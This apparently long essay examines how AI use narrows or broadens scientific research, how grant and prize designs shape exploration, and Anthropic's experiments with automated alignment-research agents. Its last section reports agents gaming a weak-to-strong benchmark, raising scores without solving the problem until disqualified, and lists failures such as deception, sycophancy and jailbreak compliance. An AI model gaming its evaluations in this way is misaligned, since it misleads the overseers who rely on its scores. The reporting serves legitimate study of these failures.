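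To find papers that used AI, the team trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise AI research from titles and abstracts. They trained it first on examples from eight AI journals and conferences, then on examples from a wider set. Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts on each paper, without seeing the model's answers. Against their labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of AI papers it found with the share of its picks that were correct. It cannot detect uses of AI that aren't evident from the title and abstract, such as asking a chatbot for ideas.

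The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders after 7.33 years on average, 1.37 years sooner than the others.

But AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used an embedding model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, then measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

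The study also reports 22% less engagement between scientists, measured by citations among papers that cite the same earlier work. Ten such papers form 45 pairs. If one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, a 22% reduction would leave about seven. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds": many people work on a popular topic without building on one another's work. Some papers in these crowds lie very close together on the map, which suggests duplicated effort.

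Hao and colleagues find that papers citing an AI paper cover a 3.46% wider range of topics than papers citing a non-AI paper, so individual AI papers do not seem to lead to narrower work. The narrowing appears when they compare AI papers as a group with non-AI papers.

Some researchers suspect that AI research goes where data are plentiful. Across topics, the correlation between AI use and how often papers mention words such as "data" and "dataset" rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.36 in 2015–2022 and 0.43 since 2023. This is a crude measure of available data, and AI papers probably use those words more than others do. AI use was barely correlated with a topic's earlier citations or its funding. But AI papers covered a narrower range even among topics with similar amounts of data, so the availability of data cannot fully explain this.

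### What the figures mean in practice

The gains for individual scientists are much smaller after allowing for selection. The study divides scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, so prolific scientists have more chances to count as AI users. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, about 2% of scientists with three papers would count as users, compared with 53% of those with 100 papers.

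Hao and colleagues partly corrected for this by matching scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with scientists who had similar records until then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24% more citations a year and published 10% more papers. Most of the raw gap therefore seems to come from differences between the two groups. The matched scientists may still differ in ways the researchers could not observe, such as a move to a richer laboratory. But if AI causes even part of the 24% difference in citations, scientists would have a strong incentive to adopt it.

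The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. It does not mean that scientists have abandoned 4.63% of topics, or that science covers less ground than it did before AI. The figure is based on a distance that depends on the single most unusual paper in each sample. A second measure, of how evenly papers spread over the map, also showed AI papers to be more concentrated, so the difference is probably real. But AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so even if each one had replaced an ordinary paper, science as a whole would hardly have narrowed.

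The difference could matter more if most papers came to use AI, but it is not clear how much more. Across subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no relationship between the range of topics and either the number of citations or how far papers changed the direction of later work. They read this as a sign that variety does no harm, but it equally suggests that a slightly narrower range does no visible harm on these measures.

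The study also provides little direct evidence about research agents. Only about 12% of its papers date from 2023 or later, and its data stop in March 2025. The most common methods include older statistical techniques and image classifiers, which need large datasets to work at all. An agent that can read, write code and plan experiments depends less on an existing dataset. The narrowing was also present in the papers from 2023 onwards, but few of those can have involved agents doing most of the work. Tang and Yang found that agents propose a narrower range of ideas than human papers contain, which is more direct evidence but covers only ideas.

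### Evidence that AI papers are more novel

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, June 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that did not, from 2004 to 2024, and measured novelty in two ways. A paper scored highly on the first measure if it cited journals that papers rarely cite together. A paper counted as novel on the second if it introduced a phrase that later papers reused.

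The table shows how much more likely AI papers were to count as novel, in percentage points, after adjusting for field, year, team size and similar factors. The first column refers to the most novel tenth of papers in a field.

| Type of paper | Unusual combination of journals | New phrase that others reused |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 16.1 | 5.0 |
| Applies an existing AI model | 19.1 | 2.3 |
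| Adapts a model to a problem in the field | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| Develops new AI methods | 10.3 | 7.3 |

AI papers also received more citations. On four measures that combined novelty with citations, they were 4.8 to 11.6 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth.

The first column is weak evidence of originality. As Ding and colleagues acknowledge, a paper that applies an image-recognition program to cells has to cite both computer science and biology, which makes its references unusual whether or not the idea is. Combining fields in this way doesn't produce new phrases as easily, and papers that only apply an existing model have just a small advantage on that measure. Before adjustment, AI papers as a whole were slightly less likely than others to introduce a new phrase (20.6% against 22.4%). The result for adapted models is more persuasive because it holds on both measures.

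The two large studies can both be right, because Ding and colleagues measured the novelty of single papers, while Hao and colleagues measured the range of a group of papers. Suppose 100 teams use the same program to look for tumours in 100 different organs and tissues. Each paper may be the first of its kind, but the 100 papers together are more alike than 100 papers that ask different questions.

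Some evidence also suggests that language models broaden what scientists read. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied papers from three large preprint collections and found that language models increased the number of manuscripts and led scientists to more diverse earlier work. Scientists who read more widely may not choose a wider range of questions, but the finding is a reason to doubt that every use of AI narrows research.

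### Cheap labour and neglected problems

Cheap research labour could also weaken the tendency to choose questions that existing data can answer, since many problems lack data only because collecting it takes too much work. Old ships' logs, for example, contain weather records that climate researchers can't use in their models until somebody transcribes them. If AI agents can do this for a hundredth of the former cost, researchers may be able to afford to study questions they had neglected.

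Whether cheaper labour changes this tendency depends on what makes the data expensive. Three hypothetical projects illustrate the difference, assuming the price of labour falls a hundredfold and other costs stay the same.

| Project | Labour before | Other costs | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses existing data | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10.1 |
| Needs old records transcribed | 100 | 20 | 120 | 21 |
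| Needs new physical measurements | 20 | 100 | 120 | 100.2 |

Both data-poor projects start out six times as expensive as the one with existing data. Once labour becomes cheap, the project that uses old records costs only about twice as much as the one with existing data, while the project that needs new measurements costs about ten times as much. Cheap labour can therefore make some neglected problems much more attractive and make others a lower priority, even though all three projects have become cheaper.

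Requarth makes a similar point in *AI won't fix a broken system*, using the example of adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a tollbooth. For the ships' logs, the delay could come from having few historians who can tell whether a transcription is right.

Hao and colleagues want AI systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data, instead of only analysing what already exists. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* adds that policymakers could reward research in data-poor areas. This seems better than discouraging the use of AI, because it deals with a likely cause of the narrowing of research and keeps the gains from AI.

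### Telling a passing phase from a lasting narrowing

Scientists usually apply a new tool first to the problems it suits best. The narrower range of AI papers could therefore be temporary, and scientists may take up harder and less well-documented problems once the convenient ones run out. If so, the link between AI use and plentiful data should weaken as a tool matures. So far the link has grown stronger with each generation of AI, but each generation also brought new tools, which scientists may again have applied to the convenient problems first.

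Following the same topics over time would be a better test than comparing AI papers with other papers, because it would show whether science as a whole is narrowing. Researchers could list topics that had little data in 2025 and count all later papers on them, whether or not they used AI. If AI papers start late but catch up, the narrowing is temporary. If the total number of papers falls because scientists leave for data-rich topics and nobody replaces them, the loss is more serious.

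Comparing scientists' topics before and after they adopt AI would help separate the effect of AI from differences in who adopts it. If they were already working on popular, data-rich topics, AI may have changed little. AI is a more likely cause if they moved to those topics after adopting it and similar scientists without AI did not.

Funders could separate the possible causes with an experiment. They could pick a set of data-poor topics, pay for good datasets in a random half of them, and give researchers in both halves equal access to agents. If research then grows mainly in the topics with new data, a lack of data was holding it back, and more datasets would help. If agents still work mostly on questions that can be scored automatically, even where data are plentiful, funders would need to change how developers train agents and how laboratories assign them.

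## What funders and companies reward

The research a funder gets depends on when it expects results and what happens if there are none, even when the money and the question are the same. A scientist who will lose a grant after one failed project has good reason to choose a project that is unlikely to fail. Funders set most of their terms when research was slow and a proposal took weeks to write, before AI sped up both.

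### Contracts that encourage exploration

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out what kind of contract leads a person to explore. In its two-period model, a worker can use a standard method with a known chance of success or try a new one with an unknown chance. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would make it look better than the standard one.

Suppose the standard method succeeds 60% of the time, while the new one has a 45% chance of always working and a 55% chance of never working. A scientist who tries the new method keeps it if it works and otherwise returns to the standard one. The table shows how many successes the funder would reward on average.

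| Terms of funding | Standard method in both periods | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Every success counts, and funding continues after a failure | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Every success counts, but funding ends after a failure | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Only first-period success counts | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Only second-period success counts, and funding continues after a failure | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Exploring produces slightly more successes overall, but the scientist will avoid it if one failure ends the funding. Rewarding only late success makes exploring by far the better choice.

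In the full model, the worker can also do nothing, and the funder cannot see what the worker chose. The best contract for exploration pays no bonus for early success, because the standard method is the most likely to produce it. The contract rewards later success and sometimes pays for early failure too. In the example, a scientist who tries the new method is about 1.4 times as likely to fail in the first period as one who uses the standard method (55% against 40%), but only 1.25 times as likely to succeed twice (45% against 36%). Early failure is therefore stronger evidence of exploration than two successes. Paying for failure also tempts people to do nothing, so the contract has to combine it with a large reward for later success.

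The funder must also commit to these terms in advance. If it writes a separate contract for each period, encouraging exploration costs more and is sometimes impossible. Manso cites a laboratory experiment in which tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success led people to innovate more.

### Two ways of funding biologists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), the best-known test of this theory outside the laboratory, compares scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American organisation, with similar scientists who relied mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure. HHMI chose people instead of projects, usually appointed them for five years, and let them change course. About 15% lost their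 appointment at the first review and 28% at the second, and recent achievements significantly affected only the second decision. Anyone who lost an appointment received two more years of funding while looking for other support.

The study followed 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. Howard Hughes picks scientists who are already doing very well, so a simple comparison would be unfair. The study estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from earlier high-impact papers, NIH funding, career age and similar facts, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators. A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. The study then dropped 49 scientists who had no good match and compared how much each group's output changed, which removes any fixed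 difference in talent.

Appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The investigators also moved further from their earlier topics and used newer keywords. The two groups published at much the same rate for the first three years, and the gap opened only after four or five, so a funder that evaluated the programme after three years would have found no benefit.

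Azoulay and colleagues also found that investigators had 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before appointment. They take this as a sign of greater risk-taking. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because total output rose by a similar amount, so the share of flops may hardly have changed.

The main weakness of the study is that the selection panel may have chosen scientists who were about to branch out anyway. Howard Hughes investigators also had more money, and per dollar they did not publish more papers than scientists on NIH grants. The results are a good argument for giving outstanding scientists long and flexible funding, but Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear how easily, or at what cost, the programme could grow.

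Cheap research labour can give scientists some of this protection even if their grants don't change. A scientist who has time for only one project, with a 10% chance of success, will probably have nothing to show at renewal. A scientist whose agents run 20 such projects has an 88% chance of at least one success if the projects are independent. Strict renewal rules should therefore discourage risky projects less than before in fields where agents can do most of the work, but about as much as before where each project takes a year of lab work.

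### What reviewers do with novel proposals

Even a patient funder has to choose among proposals, usually by asking experts. The geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to NIH in 1980 with three projects, and the reviewers unanimously disliked the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi spent most of the grant on it anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for the result. Reviewers can therefore be badly wrong, though a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

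*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) provides more systematic evidence from an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The team randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them on a ten-point scale without knowing who had written them. This produced 2,130 scores. The team measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

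A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored lower than their other features would predict. In a linear fit, scores fall by about 2.7 points from the least to the most novel proposal, roughly one standard deviation of all the scores. Reviewers also gave proposals about one point less when the subject was close to their expertise, probably because they noticed more faults.

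The finding about expertise is firmer because the team could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty. The novelty estimate uses only 689 of the scores and depends on adjustments for topic, the author's record and the proposal's length and layout. Without any adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points and could be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. The experiment is evidence that reviewers are wary of unusual ideas, but not that a funder would do better by favouring such ideas.

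If reviewers share such a bias, adding more reviewers will not remove it, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between reviewers. Adding AI reviewers that have learned to imitate human scores will not remove it either.

### The price of a new topic

Funders can also name a topic and set money aside for it. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Kyle Myers, 2019) described a study of NIH competitions that reserved $2–3 million for narrow subjects such as brain tumours in children. Scientists cared much more about how close a subject was to their past work than about the money. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the subject affected whether scientists applied about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

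From these choices, Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million in funding before changing their research by 30%, a common amount of change in the data. None of the usual NIH grants is that large. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that even a qualitatively small change would require a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year.

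Myers compared grant winners with scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had a lower chance of funding because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the chosen subject, but both effects faded after four to five years. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than cover the extra cost.

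Myers knew of no grant meant simply to help a laboratory change its focus. More flexible funding might partly serve that purpose, and the Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* suggests that grants for building research capacity could let scientists follow promising new paths.

A funder with research agents could reassign a thousand of them to research on childhood brain tumours in an afternoon. It would still need specialists to check the results, and specialists are expensive to move to a new topic. Cheap agents therefore lower the cost of starting work on a neglected topic more than the cost of checking its quality.

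### Research that pays late

In a 2015 survey cited by Requarth, 69% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said pressure for quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. Companies have an extra reason to avoid slow projects, because a patent's term usually starts long before the product is on sale. With a 20-year patent, a drug that takes three years to develop has 17 years of protected sales, while one that takes 15 years has five.

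*Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) looked for this effect in cancer drugs. A trial with very ill patients can soon show whether a drug prolongs life, but a trial with early-stage patients may take ten years or more. The Journalist's Resource reports that the study found about 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread through the body (five-year survival rate of about 10%), just over 6,000 for localised cancers (about 70%), and fewer than 500 for prevention. It also reports that, after allowing for the life-years lost to each cancer, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% less investment.

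This pattern could have causes other than commercial incentives. Patients with deadly cancers may want new drugs more, or early cancers may be harder to treat with drugs. Publicly funded trials show a similar but weaker pattern, so patents and impatient investors cannot be the whole explanation.

To separate the causes, Budish and colleagues turned to leukaemias and lymphomas. Regulators generally accept blood-cell counts as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so trials need not last long enough to measure survival. *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (American Economic Association, 2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the deadlier and the milder blood cancers, whereas for other cancers it improved mainly for the deadlier ones. From this, the economists estimated that slow trials deprived American patients diagnosed in 2003 of about 890,000 years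 of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year.

The comparison is clever, but blood cancers also differ biologically from solid tumours, which may explain some of the gap. Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* adds that the trial registry used in the study covers a non-random subset of cancer trials. The direction of the effect is more credible than the $89 billion estimate.

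Blood-cell counts predict survival reasonably well, so companies could use them here as a proxy, and this drew them towards work that they had neglected elsewhere. The economists also considered subsidies for slow projects and patents that start later, but thought that establishing more such proxies could be especially valuable. A funder who wants companies to work on a slow problem may therefore do better to pay for a good early measure of success than for more attempts. An AI company that expects to replace its current model within a year has a similar reason to avoid slow work, such as a five-year study of how using the model affects people.

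### When proposals cost almost nothing

AI has made proposals much easier to write, and funders have begun to limit submissions. NIH (2025) reported in August that AI tools had let some scientists submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since 25 September 2025, it has accepted at most six a year from each lead scientist. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially written. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reminds reviewers that they may not use AI for their critiques.

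NIH's limit on the number of applications is much easier to enforce than its ban on AI-written ones, since NIH can count applications but has to guess who wrote them. The limit does not stop anyone from using agents to decide what to send. A scientist could have them draft 1,000 proposals, score each one with an AI judge trained on past decisions, and submit the best six. Reviewers would then see fewer proposals, all selected to suit their existing preferences.

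AI may already be making grant proposals more alike. Коваленко (2026), in *ШІ ДОПОМАГАЄ ГОТУВАТИ ГРАНТОВІ ЗАЯВКИ, АЛЕ ЗВУЖУЄ РОЗМАЇТТЯ НАУКОВИХ ІДЕЙ*, summarises a study of about 6,000 American grant applications and 131,000 funded ones from 2021 to 2025. Proposals with more AI-written text were more like projects that had already won funding. Shared prose style may explain part of this, and people with conventional projects may also use AI more.

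Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) reports that the European Research Council received 7,710 applications for up to 373 of its 2027 grants for early-career scientists, compared with 4,807 applications a year earlier. The expected success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%, so reviewers now have to read about 21 applications per grant instead of 11. In 2025 the rate was about 12%, according to Think Ordo!'s *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus* (2026).

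AI may not explain all of the 60% rise, because the council also widened eligibility from scientists two to seven years past their doctorate to those up to ten years past it. Doubling the number of eligible years could produce a rise that large on its own. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, likewise attributes the pressure in Britain partly to AI and partly to tighter budgets that leave scientists with fewer grants to apply for.

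UKRI, the main public research funder in the UK, announced changes in September 2026 to speed up its decisions and respond to generative AI, but a case reported the same month showed the risk of going too fast. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications in a cybersecurity competition before any person read them. In October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that, after protests, the organisers, CRANE, had promised to look at every application again.

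*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) indicates what such a filter could lose. Six open-weight models scored 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with the panels that make the final decisions was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between panel members.

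Yusuf concludes that AI scores might help to reject the weakest proposals early or replace one of several reviewers. The second use is easier to defend. If scores follow a bell curve and the AI's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' scores, using them to reject half of all applications will eliminate about a third of those that reviewers would have ranked in the top tenth. Rejecting only the bottom 5% would do far less harm but save little work. Stronger models than Gemma 3 may do better, but the very low agreement among reviewers limits how closely any model can match their scores.

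### Grants of compute and small, fast grants

As agents do more of the labour, applicants need less money for salaries and more for compute. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission already gives scientists access to a coding agent. The department's INCITE programme, which awards time on its largest supercomputers, has long judged proposals on computational readiness as well as scientific merit. Judging readiness is sensible because an unprepared team could waste millions of processor hours, but it favours applicants who already have working code and data.

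*AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes the same problem in ordinary grants. One hypothetical researcher wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a small language, for which there is no dataset or agreed measure of success. Another proposes to study a widely used English-language system and has preliminary results. A panel can reasonably judge the second project more feasible each time, so the small language stays neglected because it was neglected before. Agents could make this worse, since they can produce preliminary results overnight for the English project but not for the small-language one.

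Compute is also only part of what a project needs. More compute will not help a laboratory that already has too few people to check its results, so a funder should let applicants spend part of a compute grant on expert checking.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened a call for alignment research, offering grants of up to £1 million and access to cloud compute. The call described alignment problems in terms familiar to specialists in areas such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, so it rewards people who can bring methods from other fields. Judging by Myers's estimates, £1 million would not shift a biomedical laboratory very far from its current research topic. Theorists may be cheaper to redirect because they have no laboratory animals or equipment to replace, and the work funded by the call uses skills they already have.

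Short research projects also suit a different kind of grant. Andy Hall's *Our Free Systems Fall Grants program* (2026) describes projects on AI and politics that newsletter subscribers paid for and researchers finished in six weeks. One grantee ran nearly 3,000 tests of whether AI models would help harm a specific person. The models refused 84% of the time overall, but only about half the time when asked directly to uncover someone's identity. Another grantee asked four models more than 30,000 times whether a local data centre would be good for a resident.

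By comparison, NIH took at least three months to review a proposal when Azoulay and colleagues wrote their study. If a pilot project takes less time than its review, a funder can pay for many pilots after a brief check and judge their results instead of what applicants promise. This would reduce the advantage of polished proposals, but it would also favour questions that can produce results in six weeks. Both of these projects consisted largely of sending questions to AI models.

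### Paying someone who has a thousand agents

Funders have several alternatives to ranking proposals by average score. They adopted most of these alternatives with human applicants in mind, and an applicant with a thousand AI agents would respond to them differently.

A lottery gives every proposal that meets a basic standard the same chance of funding. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for exploratory grants for more than a decade, and the British Academy began a trial with small grants in 2022. Novel proposals that meet the standard are not at a disadvantage, and applicants gain nothing by polishing theirs further. But a lottery favours people who submit many proposals. If 1,000 scientists each enter one acceptable proposal for 100 grants, and another scientist uses AI agents to write another 1,000 acceptable proposals, that scientist can expect to win half the grants.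 With a limit of six proposals per person, the expected number falls to 0.6. A lottery therefore needs a strict limit on entries per person, and somebody still has to check that each entry meets the standard.

A reviewer's "golden ticket" lets them fund a proposal that the other reviewers dislike. Denmark's Villum Foundation has used a version of this in a programme for unconventional ideas, with applicants' names hidden. If each of five reviewers has an independent 10% chance of loving a risky proposal, it would almost never win on average score, but there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will want to use a ticket on it. The case for golden tickets rests mostly on this kind of reasoning. Their adoption shows only that they are practical, and a funder would have to follow the chosen projects for years to learn whether they did better. An applicant with a thousand AI agents could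 have them read everything the likely reviewers have published and write a proposal to please each one. Keeping the reviewers' identities secret would make this harder.

Funders who offer prizes don't have to choose between proposals, because they pay only for a finished result. In Manso's terms, prizes reward late success but don't protect against early failure, so they suit entrants who can afford to lose. OpenAI, for example, could attempt the Millennium problems without needing the prize money. Prizes also attract many entrants to the same target, and they work only if the funder can define success in advance. Someone with a thousand agents would enter every prize that a machine can judge and ignore most of the others.

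A flat payment for each result rewards many small successes instead of one large one. Suppose a funder pays $1,000 for each confirmed fault in an AI system, and each attempt by an agent costs $20. If one attempt in 20 finds a shallow fault, each fault costs $400 to find and earns a $600 profit. If one attempt in 1,000 finds a deep fault, each costs $20,000 to find, so nobody looks for them and the funder gets many shallow faults instead. The funder may also get many false reports, because it pays for the checking. A $200 deposit, refunded only if the report is right, would make it unprofitable to send any report with less than a one-in-six chance of being right.

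The last option is to reserve a share of the budget for work that is hard to measure, so that it does not compete with projects that can be scored. Trattner and LaRosa argue for separate support for worthwhile questions on which researchers cannot yet write a competitive application. The closest thing to a trial is the money that NIH reserved for chosen topics, which changed what winners studied, but only for a few years. A reserved share should therefore be permanent, or at least last much longer than one grant.

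If a funder reserved a share of its money for work that automatic tests cannot judge, an applicant with a thousand agents would relabel ordinary projects to qualify. The agents could rewrite any project to fit the category within minutes, and automatic tests would not catch them. The funder would have to spend part of the reserved money on employing people who know the subject well enough to tell the difference.

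## Automated alignment research on problems that can be scored

An *outcome-gradable problem* is one where a computer can score each result reliably. Anthropic has used alignment problems of this kind to test *automated alignment researchers*, which are agents that do alignment research. Two of its studies compared agents that followed directions from people with agents that chose their own. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) found that agents did much better when people gave each one a different starting direction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) found that directions from experienced researchers made no difference.

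### Weak teachers and strong students

People may eventually have to train AI systems that know more than they do, and they will then give feedback containing mistakes they can't see. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), from OpenAI's Superalignment team, proposed studying this problem with a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels examples, some of them incorrectly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model may copy the mistakes, or it may use what it already knows to do better than the weak model.

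They measured success as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student's score is the strong model's performance after training on the weak labels, and the ceiling is its performance after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 75% of the time recovers 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

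PGR is a proxy measure. Researchers need the correct answers to calculate it, and people supervising a more capable system would not have them. Burns and colleagues also warned that weak models may make different kinds of mistakes than human supervisors will.

### Nine agents on one problem

Wen and colleagues used a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters and a student model with 4 billion. The models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

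The agents' advantage came partly from the amount of work they did. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's second study, that would cost $16,800, so the agents cost about as much as the people but worked seven times as long. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

The 0.97 figure is probably a little too high. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they could select methods that happened to suit the test data. They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

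### Assigned directions and self-chosen ones

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools for studying a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents chose everything else themselves and shared their findings and code. A second team of nine agents had no suggestions, improved more slowly, and finished with a PGR of a little under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline.

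To see whether the agents were spreading out, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data, combining several models, or self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They then calculated the *Shannon entropy* of the agents' choices at each point:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. The entropy H is 0 bits if all nine agents are in one family and 3.17 bits if they are in nine different ones. With five agents on self-training and two in each of two other families, it is about 1.4 bits. 2 to the power of H is closely related to the effective number of projects, and in this example it is about 2.7 families.

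The entropy of the team without suggestions soon fell sharply as its agents converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training. The team with suggestions kept using a varied set of methods. This fits the earlier evidence on crowding.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people should choose the directions. The team with suggestions had both human advice and enforced variety, so either could explain its success. Randomly drawn directions might have worked equally well. The experiment also had only one team of each kind. Agents in a team learn from one another, so one lucky discovery could improve the whole team's results, and nine agents provide much less evidence than nine independent trials would.

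In development runs, which Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale, agents did worse when given more detailed directions. Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. A disproportionate share of these ideas involved self-training, and many that sounded well founded failed in practice. An agent that started with a vague direction could drop such an idea after the first bad result. Agents also did worse when they followed a fixed sequence of research steps than when they decided how to work, because the sequence pushed them into full experiments before they had tested the main assumption with a small one.

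Wen and colleagues suggest that variety may partly replace research taste. They expected many of the directions to fail, but some of those succeeded. One method kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted how the strong model already grouped similar examples, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Five quite different methods that they describe in detail scored between 0.62 and 0.93, all far above the human baseline. A laboratory that pursued only its researchers' favourites might have missed some of these methods.

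This argument for variety is good here, where a training run takes less than two hours and a computer ranks the results, but much weaker where trials are slow or need an expert's judgement.

### Results outside the original test

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods from the chat task on mathematics and coding, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on coding worse. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

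The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. It raised the score by 0.5 points, within the range of random variation. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the strong model's preferences. On Anthropic's data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. The trial shows that a high score on a small test can bring little improvement elsewhere, but it doesn't show that such methods fail on large models, because the researchers made only a simple attempt and think a better one might work.

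### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues gave agents a broader set of problems. They chose ten *alignment failures*, ways in which a model behaves differently from what its developers intend. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). All ten already had public benchmarks. They chose benchmarked problems partly for safety, because people may miss agents' errors on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

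For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then looked for a way to train the failure out of an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, an agent proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted the score on a leaderboard that all five agents could see. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

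The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The program then took the *geometric mean* of the shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Three shares of 0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.5. Shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 also average 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0, so a method gets no credit if it leaves any benchmark unimproved. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

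For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a further benchmark hidden from the agents. The best methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size. They did well on almost every comparison in Petri, an automated audit in which another model generates new situations and converses with the model being tested.

Chen and colleagues also report an early trial on a much more capable model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. This is more encouraging than the earlier attempt on Sonnet 4, though the agent was working to improve the score on the same kind of audit that measured its success.

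### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours to write up each idea for a training method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen's team implemented each one and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

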